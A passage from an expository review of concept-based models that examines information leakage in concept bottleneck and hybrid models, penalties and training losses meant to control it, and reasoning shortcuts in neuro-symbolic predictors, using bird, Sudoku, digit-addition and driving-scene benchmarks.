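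Accuracy might have fallen because CLIP's labels gave the concepts a different meaning, so that the true values misled the head, or because the head relied on leakage. To find out, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each of the model's concept scores to 0 or 1. This doesn't change any predicted concept, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. They conclude that the models relied on information in the scores beyond the concept values. They saw the same drop on two real datasets.

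The test is easy to run because it requires only the final labels. However, it detects only information that the head uses, while CTL also counts information that the head does not use. Part of the fall in accuracy may also come from removing the detector's genuine uncertainty about a concept, and that uncertainty is less worrying than a hidden estimate of the label.

Because the researchers know which concepts matter, they can also test whether leakage makes up for a missing concept. The rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointed or flat. One concept set replaced this distinction with six specific foot shapes, the only ones in the training images. In the test images, 40% of the robots had feet of a different shape, so all six foot concepts were false for them. Even with every concept corrected, the ordinary model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of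 the others.

Three other designs can pass information beyond the listed concepts from the image to the label prediction. With corrected concepts, none of them did better than an ordinary network without concepts, which was right on 88% of robots. In the concept embedding model, the embeddings contained the missing information, but in a form that a head trained on the familiar robots could not reliably use. A small classifier trained on the embeddings of robots with the unfamiliar feet distinguished pointed from flat feet with 99% accuracy, while classifiers trained only on the familiar feet got between 30% and 90%.

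Measuring leakage in concept scores is also not very informative when the model doesn't use them to predict the label. One of the designs, an energy-based concept bottleneck model, initially predicts the label, before any intervention, from an internal representation of the image that it also uses to detect concepts. Its concept scores could have almost no leakage because the label information doesn't pass through them, so a low CTL is reassuring only if the head depends on the concept layer.

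The benefit of correcting concepts also depends on who or what corrects them. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model, each about 80% accurate overall. With the rule's concepts and the correctly labelled foot shapes, the expert's corrections gave the ordinary model 42% of the benefit of perfect corrections, and the language model's gave it 11%. Most of the language model's mistakes were about knees, which needed correcting most often. When the researchers swapped the expert's and the language model's answers about knees, the gains swapped too. Poor results from an intervention may therefore be due to errors in the corrections rather than leakage.

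The second benchmark shows how small concept errors add up without leakage. A model checks a completed Sudoku board using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and the board is valid only if all 27 are true. If each detector is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 24% of boards have at least one wrong concept. At an error rate of 2.5%, about half do. In the experiment, making the digits harder to read reduced each detector's accuracy by a few percentage points, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

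### Penalising information during training

A developer can also try to prevent leakage by adding a penalty to the training objective. Galliamov and colleagues penalise the total information that the concept scores contain about the input. In a simplified form, one version of their objective minimises

label error + concept error + β · I(X; Ĉ),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This is an information bottleneck, a method that keeps the information needed for a task and discards the rest. The researchers need an estimator for the mutual information, but they don't need to change the network's structure or collect more labels.

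In the coin-flip task, the penalty prevents leakage only if its weight β is large enough. A leaky unit whose scores are very close to 0 and 1 has negligible concept error. It carries 2 bits about the input, one for the concept and one for the label. A pure unit carries only 1 bit, but its head can predict the label only at chance, which gives a label error of ln 2. One bit is ln 2 in the units of the label error, so the objective is 2β ln 2 for the leaky unit and (1 + β) ln 2 for the pure one. Training therefore favours the leaky unit whenever β is below 1. Galliamov and colleagues used β = 0.5.

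At that setting, the penalty should still remove extra information that does not help predict the label, such as background brightness. It also applies to information a unit needs to represent its own concept, so a higher β may reduce concept accuracy.

Galliamov and colleagues tested the method on six types of model, training each with and without the penalty. The results for three of them on the bird photographs follow.

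| Model | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | OIS × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 70.8% → 72.6% | 95.6% → 95.8% | 4.69 → 2.00 |
| Hard, joint | 65.0% → 65.5% | 95.6% → 95.1% | 4.31 → 2.56 |
| Hard, independent | 64.4% → 69.1% | 95.6% → 95.2% | 3.77 → 3.69 |

On AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, this version changed no model's label accuracy by more than half a percentage point, and concept accuracy often fell slightly. On aPY, a more varied set of everyday objects, the soft joint model improved from 79.7% to 86.0%.

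Interventions also worked better with the penalty. As the researchers corrected more groups of concepts, the soft joint model's accuracy rose steadily instead of dipping partway through, and its average over the whole series on the bird dataset increased from 54% to 65%. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced 64 of the bird concepts with random ones, with the average at 32% without the penalty and 29% with it.

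The penalty therefore seems useful, but it is not clear that it works by reducing leakage. Of the three models, the hard independent model gained the most label accuracy, although its OIS hardly changed. Galliamov and colleagues measured leakage only with the OIS and NIS, which Parisini and colleagues found unreliable. A penalty that reduces leakage should also have more effect as it gets stronger, but their tests of six values of β were inconclusive.

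Galliamov and colleagues' estimates of mutual information are even harder to reconcile with the intended mechanism, because the ordinary concept bottleneck models compressed the input more than the penalised models did. They suggest that the ordinary models discard useful information along with the noise, while the penalty makes the compression more selective. This is possible, but it means that the improvement did not come from simply reducing the total information.

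One version of the method's penalty made training unstable, apparently because the term for the concepts' entropy interfered with the part of the network that processes the image. The researchers fixed this by stopping the term from updating that part. They tuned the settings on only one type of model because they had limited computing power.

Training could also penalise the surplus I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y) directly, so that a unit encoding only its own concept would incur no penalty. The nearest-neighbour estimate isn't suitable for this, because its counts change in jumps and training needs an error that changes smoothly with the network's weights. A smooth estimate would make the penalty possible, but the model would still lose whatever accuracy it had gained from leakage. In the coin-flip task, an effective penalty would reduce label accuracy from 100% to 50%, because the only named concept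 is irrelevant to the label.

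## Birds with 22 concepts: whether all extra information should be removed

Few real concept sets are as uninformative as the one in the coin-flip task, but most lack something the label depends on. The developer can then restrict the model to the named concepts, or let it also use unnamed information and get more labels right. Researchers disagree about which is better, and the main experiment in the dispute uses bird photographs with only 22 concepts.

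### When the concepts do not settle the label

A concept set is complete if the input adds almost nothing about the label for someone who already knows the true concepts:

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0.

Suppose four species are equally common and the only concept is "has a red wing", which is true of two of them. Identifying the species takes 2 bits. The concept supplies 1 bit and the rest of the photograph supplies the other, so I(Y; X | C) = 1 bit. A model whose score contains no information beyond the true concept can only guess between two species, so its accuracy is at most 50%, however good its concept detector and head are. Havasi and colleagues' completeness score, I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X), is 1/2 here.

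Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete, because annotating many concepts for every image is expensive and developers can't easily tell in advance which ones a task will need. Having another model supply the concepts doesn't solve this, since networks built that way are still usually less accurate than ordinary ones.

The 112 bird concepts of Koh and colleagues form 28 groups of mutually exclusive concepts, such as the possible wing colours. This full set is complete by construction, because the majority vote gave each species its own list of concept labels. To create an incomplete set, Espinosa Zarlenga kept a random quarter of the groups, which together contain 22 concepts.

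### Two designs that keep the extra information

In a concept embedding model, each concept has a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, instead of a single score. Espinosa Zarlenga was the lead author of the 2022 paper that introduced this design. It works as follows:

1. For each concept i, the network computes two vectors from the image, v_i⁺ for when the concept is present and v_i⁻ for when it is absent.
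2. A small layer uses both vectors to compute a soft score p_i, which the concept labels supervise.
3. The network mixes the two vectors in proportion to the score: v_i = p_i · v_i⁺ + (1 − p_i) · v_i⁻.
4. The head receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts, joined end to end.

The head receives 352 numbers, 16 for each of the 22 concepts. To correct a concept, the user sets p_i to 1 or 0, so the head receives v_i⁺ or v_i⁻ in full. Training also includes random interventions, which replace some scores with their true values and teach the head to respond when a score changes. In the bird experiments, each concept's score had a 25% chance of being replaced.

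With this design, the coin-flip task can be solved even after the concept is corrected. Suppose that v⁺ = (1, y) and v⁻ = (0, y), where y is the label. The mixed vector is then (p, y). Correcting the concept changes only the first number, so the head still gets every label right. In the original version, with one score, the same correction reduced accuracy to 50%.

A hybrid model keeps one score per concept and adds units without concept labels. The head receives both, and an intervention overwrites only the concept scores. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this with a single extra unit in their three-number task. Espinosa Zarlenga's main hybrid model has 500 extra units alongside the 22 concept units.

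The effect of interventions depends heavily on where the extra information is stored. Espinosa Zarlenga also tested an animal dataset with only 9 of its 85 concepts. An ordinary joint model, trained with the new loss described below, started out more accurate than a leak-free one, but its accuracy dropped as a simulated user corrected its concepts. Each correction replaced the number representing a concept, which erased the extra information stored in that number. Hybrid and embedding models trained with the same loss improved with corrections.

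### The case against concept embeddings

Parisini and colleagues object that the concept labels train only the score p_i, so the vectors can contain anything in the image that helps predict the species. A user sees a score of 0.97 for "red wing", but the head receives 16 numbers that may describe the bird's beak or the species itself.

They also warn against treating good intervention results as evidence that a model doesn't leak. For example, the vector (p, y) has the highest possible concepts-task leakage, yet interventions work perfectly. Poor results can reveal leakage only if the corrections destroy it.

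The paper's claim about concept embedding models became milder between the 2025 preprint and the 2026 journal version. The preprint's abstract reported strong evidence of substantial leakage in these models, whatever the settings. In the journal version, Parisini and colleagues present the models as a case study and describe the leakage about the label as being there by design. That is fairer, since the vectors are meant to carry information that the concepts lack. The finding that vectors for one concept also leak information about others remains a more serious criticism, because a vector for the wing doesn't need to describe the beak if the beak has its own vector.

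### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning defends leakage, arguing that it can do harm but doesn't always. The paper calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. To state them, we divide each concept's representation Ĉ_i into C̄_i, the part that an intervention overwrites, and R_i, the rest. In a hybrid model, C̄_i is the concept's score, and all concepts share the 500 unlabelled units as R.

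**Sufficiency** means that R contains everything about the label that the input has and the true concepts lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

**Localisation** means that the overwritten part supplies as much about the label, given everything else in the concept layer, as the true concept does given the other true concepts:

I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_{−i}) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_{−i}),

where the subscript −i stands for all concepts except i.

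With four species and one concept, R would ideally contain only the bit that separates the two red-winged species from each other and the other two species from each other. If R were random noise, sufficiency would fail. If R encoded the complete species, sufficiency would hold but localisation would fail, because the score would add 0 bits beyond R, while the true concept carries 1 bit. A head could then predict the species without using the score, in which case correcting the score would have no effect.

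To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective. It is the label error after replacing every predicted concept with its true value:

L_int = E[L(f(g(x) with C set to c), y)].

Computing L_int takes only one extra pass through the head for each training example. In a hybrid model, the term encourages the unlabelled units to supply information that the true concepts lack, as in the side channel of Havasi and colleagues. As the weight on L_int grows, the head's training approaches independent training.

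A short proof connects L_int to sufficiency. If the label error is cross-entropy and the head is as good as possible, the lowest error it can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the label:

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

Training can't change H(Y | C), which depends only on the data. Minimising the error therefore maximises I(Y; R | C), the quantity in the sufficiency condition.

The proof doesn't extend to localisation because it puts no limit on what R contains. It assumes that an intervention inserts the true concepts and leaves R unchanged, but an R that fully encodes the species also minimises L_int. Espinosa Zarlenga recognises that sufficiency doesn't guarantee localisation, but hypothesises that localisation should follow anyway because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the concept values supplied during training is simpler than learning to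 encode the same information again.

In an experiment that supports this, Espinosa Zarlenga assigned a concept to each of 22 units in an ordinary network's second-to-last layer and trained the network with L_int but no concept error. The units then predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%, and corrections raised the network's accuracy. Inserting the true values was apparently enough to give the units roughly the right meaning.

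An AUC of 80.8% shows that a unit contains information about its concept, but localisation also depends on how much of that information the other units duplicate, which the experiment doesn't measure. According to the paper, directly optimising localisation is probably intractable when the representation has many dimensions. For now, localisation is inferred from how the models respond to corrections.

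### The hybrid model against a leak-free one

Without L_int, the large hybrid model and concept embedding models trained without random interventions hardly responded to corrections on the 22-concept task. Adding L_int with a weight of 5 made both responsive. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the resulting hybrid model with an independently trained concept bottleneck model, which leaks so little that it serves as the leak-free reference.

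Both models have a linear head, which computes a weighted total for each species and predicts the species with the highest total. The last column shows how many of a species' five largest weights are the same as in the leak-free model, averaged over species.

| Model | Label accuracy | Concept AUC | Shared top-five weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak-free | 47.61% | 93.90% | 4.45 (with a second leak-free model) |
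| Hybrid with L_int | 73.31% | 93.65% | 4.31 |
| Hybrid without L_int | not given | not given | 2.01 |

The hybrid model is almost 26 percentage points more accurate than the leak-free model, and its concept predictions are about as good. The two models' largest weights also agree nearly as well as those of two leak-free models trained from different random starting points. Five weights picked at random from all 522 would have, on average, fewer than 0.05 weights in common with the leak-free model's top five.

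Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the usual measures give no reason to call the hybrid model less interpretable, and also argues that critics can't support their claim until they define interpretability in a way that would let evidence prove them wrong. That demand is reasonable, and the results refute the claim that leakage always ruins interventions.

The size of the accuracy gap is harder to interpret, since a leak-free model can fail because a concept is missing or because it predicts one of its concepts wrongly. Parisini and colleagues also tested 22 bird concepts, though perhaps not the same 22, and a head given the concepts' true values was about 84% accurate. If Espinosa Zarlenga's set is similarly informative, missing concepts explain only about 16 percentage points of the leak-free model's errors, and wrongly predicted concepts explain about 36.

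Small mistakes could easily add up to that much, as they did in the Sudoku benchmark. If each of the 22 concepts were wrong 3% of the time, independently of the others, all 22 would be right for only 51% of the birds.

So the 500 units may help partly by holding a second copy of the concept information, which the head can use when a detector is wrong. This would raise accuracy, but localisation is supposed to exclude such duplication. The training objective still includes the ordinary label error, which rewards the copy. Comparing the models after correcting all 22 concepts better separates the effect of this copy from the effect of information that the true concepts lack. The hybrid model still did better in that comparison, so at least some of its advantage comes from the additional information.

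### What the largest weights leave out

The agreement between top-five weights shows that the hybrid model's head gives large weights to similar concepts. Those concepts may still not decide the prediction, because the 500 unlabelled units also contribute. Suppose the five largest weights all belong to concepts and each adds 2 points to a robin's total, 10 points altogether. If each unlabelled unit adds only 0.05 points to a sparrow's total, together they add 25 points, and the model predicts "sparrow" because of units that a list of the five largest weights would leave out.

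The sizes of the weights aren't comparable either. A concept score lies between 0 and 1, while the unlabelled units have no fixed range. A unit whose values are ten times as large has the same influence with a weight a tenth as large. A better comparison would multiply the size of each weight by how much its unit varies between images, then add up the results separately for each kind of unit.

A more direct check is to switch the unlabelled units off. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, do this by giving those units the same values for every image, such as their averages over the training data. The prediction then varies only with the concepts. Their sidechannel independence score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the model predicts the same label either way:

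SIS = P(label with the units on = label with the units off).

A score of 1 means that the extra units never change the answer. Debot and Marra estimate the score from test images. With 1,000 of them, the inequality they use guarantees with 95% confidence that the estimate is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true value. (Their own example gives a margin of 2 points, which is too narrow.)

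Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't report the hybrid model's SIS, but we can work out an upper limit from its accuracy if we assume that switching off the 500 units would leave it no more accurate than the leak-free model. Its accuracy would then fall by at least 25.7 percentage points, so at least 25.7% of its predictions would change, and its SIS could be no higher than about 74%.

Debot and Marra found low scores in several designs with unlabelled channels when they trained the models only for accuracy, even on a task where the concepts contained everything needed and the head was flexible enough to use them. In a linear head they examined, which predicts whether a face looks young, many of the largest weights were on unlabelled units, unlike in Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model. L_int might explain the difference, but the datasets and training methods also differ.

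They then added a penalty for any difference between the predictions with the channel on and off. The largest weights moved to named concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. Interventions also worked better. Accuracy fell much more when a linear head had to learn a complicated relationship between the concepts and the label. Even with a complete concept set, such a head could not be both accurate and independent of its unlabelled units.

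Completeness doesn't guarantee that a model uses its concepts. In one of Debot and Marra's examples, the concepts determine the label, but a single unlabelled unit computes that label from the same information and the head gives the unit all the weight. Havasi and colleagues' completeness score is 1 because the unit contains no information that the concepts lack, yet nobody can see how any concept affected the prediction.

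This is why Debot and Marra separate two kinds of interpretability. A model is functionally interpretable if people can understand how its head combines the inputs, as they can with a few weights or a short rule. It is representation interpretable if the inputs have a known meaning. The hybrid model's linear head is functionally interpretable, but 500 of its 522 inputs have no known meaning. Espinosa Zarlenga's weight comparison tests how the head combines the named inputs, whereas Parisini and colleagues object mainly to inputs without a known meaning.

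### Correcting only some of the concepts

L_int trains a model for the case in which the user corrects every concept, but real users will usually correct only a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens then. Researchers from both sides of the dispute co-wrote it, including Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, a senior author of the Parisini paper.

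They first prove that a correct intervention can do unlimited damage even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. Let the concept C and a missing factor U be independent fair coin flips, and let the label be C + 10U. The concept detector is wrong 1% of the time. One unlabelled unit, Z, is 1 if the *predicted* concept differs from U and 0 if they match. The head can recover U by comparing Z with the predicted concept.

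Take a case where C and U are both 1, so the label is 11, but the detector outputs 0:

| | Concept value | Z | U as the head recovers it | Predicted label | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Correcting the concept makes the head decode Z incorrectly, because Z still refers to the old, mistaken value. Averaged over all inputs, the squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. Replacing the 10 in the label with a larger number can make this increase arbitrarily large. Z falls short of sufficiency by only 0.08 bits out of 1, and a more accurate detector would shrink that gap.

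The result is less damaging to Espinosa Zarlenga's position than it may appear. The position paper already warned that properties of the representation can't guarantee useful interventions, because an intervention's usefulness also depends on the head. Training with L_int would penalise this model heavily, since its error is large after the correction, and a unit that simply stored U would do much better. However, the example shows that the two conditions can't be used to test whether leakage is safe.

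To test L_int itself, Verghese and colleagues drew up 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and trained three hybrid models on each. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. An order counts as harmful if the average label error is at any point higher than it was with no corrections.

With no additional loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the label error by 0.0198 on average. With L_int, it lowered the error by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction orders still increased the error at some point before the end. The largest increase along the way was small, averaging 0.0054. However, these figures are averages over many photographs, and a correction that barely changes the average can still change the label for a particular bird.

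Part of the explanation is that a half-corrected concept layer is unlike the inputs the head was trained on. Some concepts have their true values, others still have predicted ones, and the unlabelled units still fit the original predictions. The problem was worse for concept sets that left more of the label unexplained. It can also arise with a complete set if a user corrects one of two related concepts and leaves the other wrong.

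Verghese and colleagues therefore add a second loss. During training, they choose a random set S of concepts to correct and one further concept i, and penalise any increase in label error that results from correcting i as well:

L_mono = E[max(0, error with S and i corrected − error with S corrected)].

This loss can change the head and the unlabelled units but not the concept predictions, so the network can't reduce the penalty by distorting its concept scores. Together with L_int, it cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average largest increase to 0.0004. Label accuracy was about 78% for all three kinds of model.

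Concept accuracy was slightly less stable. L_int raised the average squared concept error from 0.141 to 0.156, and adding L_mono lowered it only to 0.146. In Espinosa Zarlenga's comparison, models predicted the concepts about equally well with and without leakage, so L_int's effect on concept error may depend on the concept set. The random orders are also a limitation, because users would probably start with the concepts that look most suspicious.

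### Who needs a full explanation

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still worth having. If the concepts are incomplete, a leak-free model can also explain its predictions only partially, and it makes many more mistakes. A birdwatcher who mainly wants the right species, along with some of the visible reasons for it, would do better with the hybrid model.

But this argument conflates explaining a bird's species with explaining a model's prediction. The 22 concepts in a leak-free model can't fully explain why a bird belongs to its species, because some of the relevant traits are missing. They can fully explain the model's prediction, even a wrong one, because the head receives no other information. With the hybrid model, a user can't fully explain the species or the prediction.

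The difference matters to someone who has to rule out a reason for a prediction rather than find one. Suppose a hospital wants to be sure that a diagnosis doesn't depend on which scanner took the image. With a leak-free model, staff can check that the scanner doesn't influence the concept scores. With 500 unlabelled units, they would have to search those as well, and correcting every concept would not remove the scanner's influence. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about such shortcuts are legitimate but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general. Shortcuts do arise in neural networks generally, but being able to detect them is one reason to choose a concept-based model.

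Debot and Marra's method lets users decide case by case. They can run the model with the unlabelled units on and then off. If the predicted label stays the same, the concepts are enough to produce it, and the concept-based explanation is complete for that input. If the label changes, the prediction depends on something unnamed. Developers could collect such cases and look for a trait that annotators could label. The test works only if the concept scores are themselves free of leakage, so Debot and Marra round them to 0 or 1 and keep the label error from adjusting them.

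## Digit addition and traffic lights: correct answers from wrongly assigned concepts

All the models so far learned their concepts at least partly from human labels. Other networks get no concept labels and instead learn concepts from the final label and a known rule for deriving it from the concepts. This saves the cost of annotation, and people can read the rule. But a network can follow a correct rule and get every label right even when its concepts have the wrong meanings.

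### Learning concepts from a rule

A neuro-symbolic predictor is a neural network followed by such a rule, which developers write in logic or arithmetic. The network predicts concepts from the input, as in a concept bottleneck model, and the rule replaces the head. In the standard test task, the input is a pair of handwritten MNIST digits, the concepts are the two digits, and the label is their sum. The network is trained without labels for the individual digits.

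DeepProbLog, one of the best-known systems, handles the rule with probabilities. The network gives each combination of concepts c a probability p(c | x), and the probability of a label y is the total for all combinations that lead to it:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c for which the rule gives y.

For example, the probability of a sum of 1 is p(0, 1) + p(1, 0). Training raises this total when 1 is the correct sum, regardless of which combination the probability comes from.

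Two other systems appear in the experiments below. The semantic loss penalises a network for concepts that are inconsistent with the rule and the correct label, while a separate neural layer predicts the label. Logic tensor networks turn the rule into a formula with degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) lists the benefits that developers expect from such systems. Predictions can be accurate and obey the rule, people can inspect the concepts behind them, and developers can reuse the concept predictor with a different rule. Inspection and reuse require the concepts to have their intended meanings.

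### Two ways to read three digits

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) study reasoning shortcuts in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. A reasoning shortcut is an assignment of concepts that gives the correct label for every training example even though the concepts do not have their intended meanings.

Suppose a digit reader trains only on the sums 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2, and that the same network reads each image separately. Let a₀, a₁ and a₂ be the values it gives to images of a 0, a 1 and a 2. The training data require

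a₀ + a₁ = 1 and a₀ + a₂ = 2.

If a₀ is 0, then a₁ is 1 and a₂ is 2, as intended. If a₀ is 1, then a₁ is 0 and a₂ is 1. A larger a₀ would make a₁ negative, so exactly two assignments fit.

| Training pair | Correct sum | Intended reading | Shortcut reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 + 0 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 0 + 2 | 1 + 1 |

Even a million more images of these two pairs would not favour either reading. Adding the sum 0 + 0 = 0 would rule out the shortcut because it forces a₀ to be 0. Requiring different digits to receive different concepts would also work, since the shortcut assigns 1 to both 0 and 2.

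The shortcut predicts every sum correctly without leakage, even though it misidentifies every digit. If the two pairs are equally common, the second digit carries 1 bit about the sum whether the digits are read correctly or through the shortcut, and the first digit carries none because it never changes. The concepts are hard values with no hidden content, but their meanings differ from the human labels.

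Correcting both digits gives the right sum because the addition rule is correct, but correcting only the first digit turns 1 + 0 into 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 into 0 + 1, which makes both sums wrong. A test that corrects every concept at once, like the intervention penalty used on the synthetic datasets, would therefore miss the problem.

### Counting the shortcuts

The same reasoning works for any rule. Let g be a combination of true concept values, such as (0, 2), and let α(g) be the combination that the network predicts for it. Let β be the rule, which turns a combination into a label. An assignment α fits the training data if

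β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the data.

The counting theorem of Marconato and colleagues covers only solutions in which the network always gives the same prediction for the same g. Among these, the number of optimal solutions equals the number of assignments that fit. One such assignment is the intended one, α(g) = g, and all the others are shortcuts. The theorem assumes that the input determines the true concepts and that the concepts determine the label.

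If n combinations of concept values lead to the same label, the network can map each of them to any of the n and still predict that label correctly, which gives nⁿ possibilities. When the data contain every combination and the network can represent any assignment, the total number of assignments that fit is the product of these numbers over all labels. For example, if the label is whether two bits differ, two combinations lead to each label, so 2² × 2² = 16 assignments fit, and 15 of them are shortcuts. With three bits and a label that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, the total is 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536.

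Restricting the network leaves far fewer shortcuts. If one shared reader handles each bit separately, the only possible shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. Flipping two bits doesn't change whether they differ, so the two-bit task has one shortcut. Flipping three bits turns an odd number of 1s into an even number, so the three-bit task has none.

Digit addition with all 100 pairs also has no shortcuts for a shared reader, because the data include each digit paired with itself. The pair 7 and 7 has the sum 14, so a₇ must be 7. The 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues describes a more general result by Wang and colleagues. If the same reader handles every object, and inputs made of one repeated concept have a different label for each concept, then a low enough label error guarantees a low concept error.

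The theorem counts solutions but doesn't give the probability that training reaches any of them. A model could still learn the intended concepts on a task with many shortcuts. It can also fail to learn them when there are no shortcuts, if training gets stuck.

### Red lights and pedestrians

In the driving example, a car must stop if it detects a red light or a pedestrian. A network that classifies every pedestrian as a red light still stops at the right times, even if the training data contain every possible scene. Of the four combinations of the two concepts, one means "go" and three mean "stop". There are therefore 1¹ × 3³ = 27 ways to map true combinations to predicted ones without changing the action, and the 26 that get a concept wrong are shortcuts.

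The car drives correctly as long as the rule stays the same. But if a developer reused the concept predictor in an autonomous ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would treat a pedestrian as a red light and drive on.

The 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues also describes less dramatic consequences. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is that the light was red. An engineer who uses the network's concepts to verify that the car always stops for pedestrians is checking the wrong property. If the developer later adds stop signs as a concept, the network may confuse them with red lights too. These problems don't affect someone who needs only correct labels under the original rule.

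### Experiments with digits

Marconato and colleagues first tested whether networks learn shortcuts even from complete data. They used the three-bit task and digit addition with all 100 pairs, and trained each of the three systems until they had 30 models that predicted the labels nearly optimally. When the network processed the whole input at once, all of the three-bit models and 83% to 100% of the addition models, depending on the system, learned a shortcut. No model learned one when the network processed each bit or digit separately.

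They then trained on only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with even digits and eight with odd digits. These pairs give the following sums:

- **Even digits:** 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12.
- **Odd digits:** 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12.

A shared reader is no longer enough to ensure that each digit gets its correct value. Once we choose a value for the digit 6, the four even sums determine the other even digits. Choosing any value from 1 to 6 keeps them all between 0 and 9, so the even digits have six solutions. The odd digits also have six, so 36 assignments fit the sums. (The paper's appendix gives 49, but solving the equations gives 36.) One shortcut uses only three values. It reads 0, 1, 5 and 6 as 3, reads 2, 3, 7 and 8 as 5, and reads 4 and 9 as 7.

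The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine how often a predicted value is right with the share of true values the model finds. The entropy penalty is smallest when the network uses all ten digits equally often. The reconstruction penalty measures how badly a second network redraws the images from the predicted concepts and a separate description of the handwriting style. The researchers supplied concept labels only for the digits 4 and 9.

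| Remedy | DeepProbLog: label / concept | Semantic loss: label / concept | Logic tensor networks: label / concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Concept labels and entropy | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
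| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Without remedies, the semantic loss and logic tensor networks predicted almost every sum correctly but got almost every digit wrong. DeepProbLog's label score of 85.1 means many of its runs weren't optimal, so not all of its bad concepts are shortcuts in the strict sense.

Concept labels for 4 and 9 should have been enough to identify every digit, because fixing those two determines the others. Yet on their own they hardly helped DeepProbLog or logic tensor networks, apparently because training settled on poor solutions that did not fit the few concept labels. The entropy penalty may have helped by discouraging solutions with only three values. On its own, it can't rule out a shortcut that uses all ten digits but reads every even digit as odd and every odd digit as even. The semantic loss benefited least from combining the labels with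 the penalty, probably because its separate label layer can compensate for wrong concepts.

Adding a second task worked much better. The researchers used only the digit pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), and asked for the sum, the product or both.

| Task | DeepProbLog: label / concept | Semantic loss: label / concept | Logic tensor networks: label / concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
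| Product | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Both | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

The sum equations alone allow the shortcut from the three-digit example, with the network now also reading 3 as 4. The product equations alone force a₀ to be 0, but a₂ can be anything because zero times any digit is zero. They also allow the network to swap 1 and 3. When both sets are used, the products fix a₀ and the sums then fix the other values.

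### Experiments with driving scenes

BDD-OIA contains frames from real driving videos, about 16,000 of them for training. Each frame has labels for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right) and for 21 concepts, such as "red light" and "obstacle on the left". Rules connect the concepts to the actions and to one another. If the network can represent any assignment of concepts, the number of shortcuts is enormous. For stopping alone, 280 combinations of concepts lead to the same label, which gives 280²⁸⁰ possible assignments.

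Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog for this task because it guarantees that predictions obey the rules. For comparison, they trained a network on concept labels alone and applied the rules afterwards. They also included an earlier concept bottleneck model with extra unlabelled units and a learned head.

| Model | Label score (F1) | Concept score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
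| DeepProbLog with entropy | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| DeepProbLog with concept labels and entropy | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only, rules applied afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Concept bottleneck model with unlabelled units | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Training DeepProbLog with concept labels raised its concept score by 21 points and lowered its label score by about 3. As with the knee X-rays, a developer who compared only label scores would choose the model with worse concepts.

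Shortcuts explain only part of the low concept score. Even networks trained on every concept label reached only about 60, so some of these concepts are hard to predict from the frames or are badly annotated. The researchers found that many frames in which a left turn was possible lacked the concept labels needed to infer it. The 21-point difference is a better indication of how much learning without concept labels lowers the score.

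### What each remedy rules out

The counting theorem shows that a remedy can change the rule, add combinations to the training data, add a requirement to the training objective, or restrict the assignments the network can represent.

| Remedy | What it rules out | What it can leave | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks | Assignments that break the rule of any task | Assignments that satisfy all the rules | Labels for every task |
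| Concept labels | Assignments that contradict a label | Wrong readings of unlabelled concepts or combinations | Annotation |
| Reconstruction | Merging different concepts into one | Swapping concepts | A second network, and harder training |
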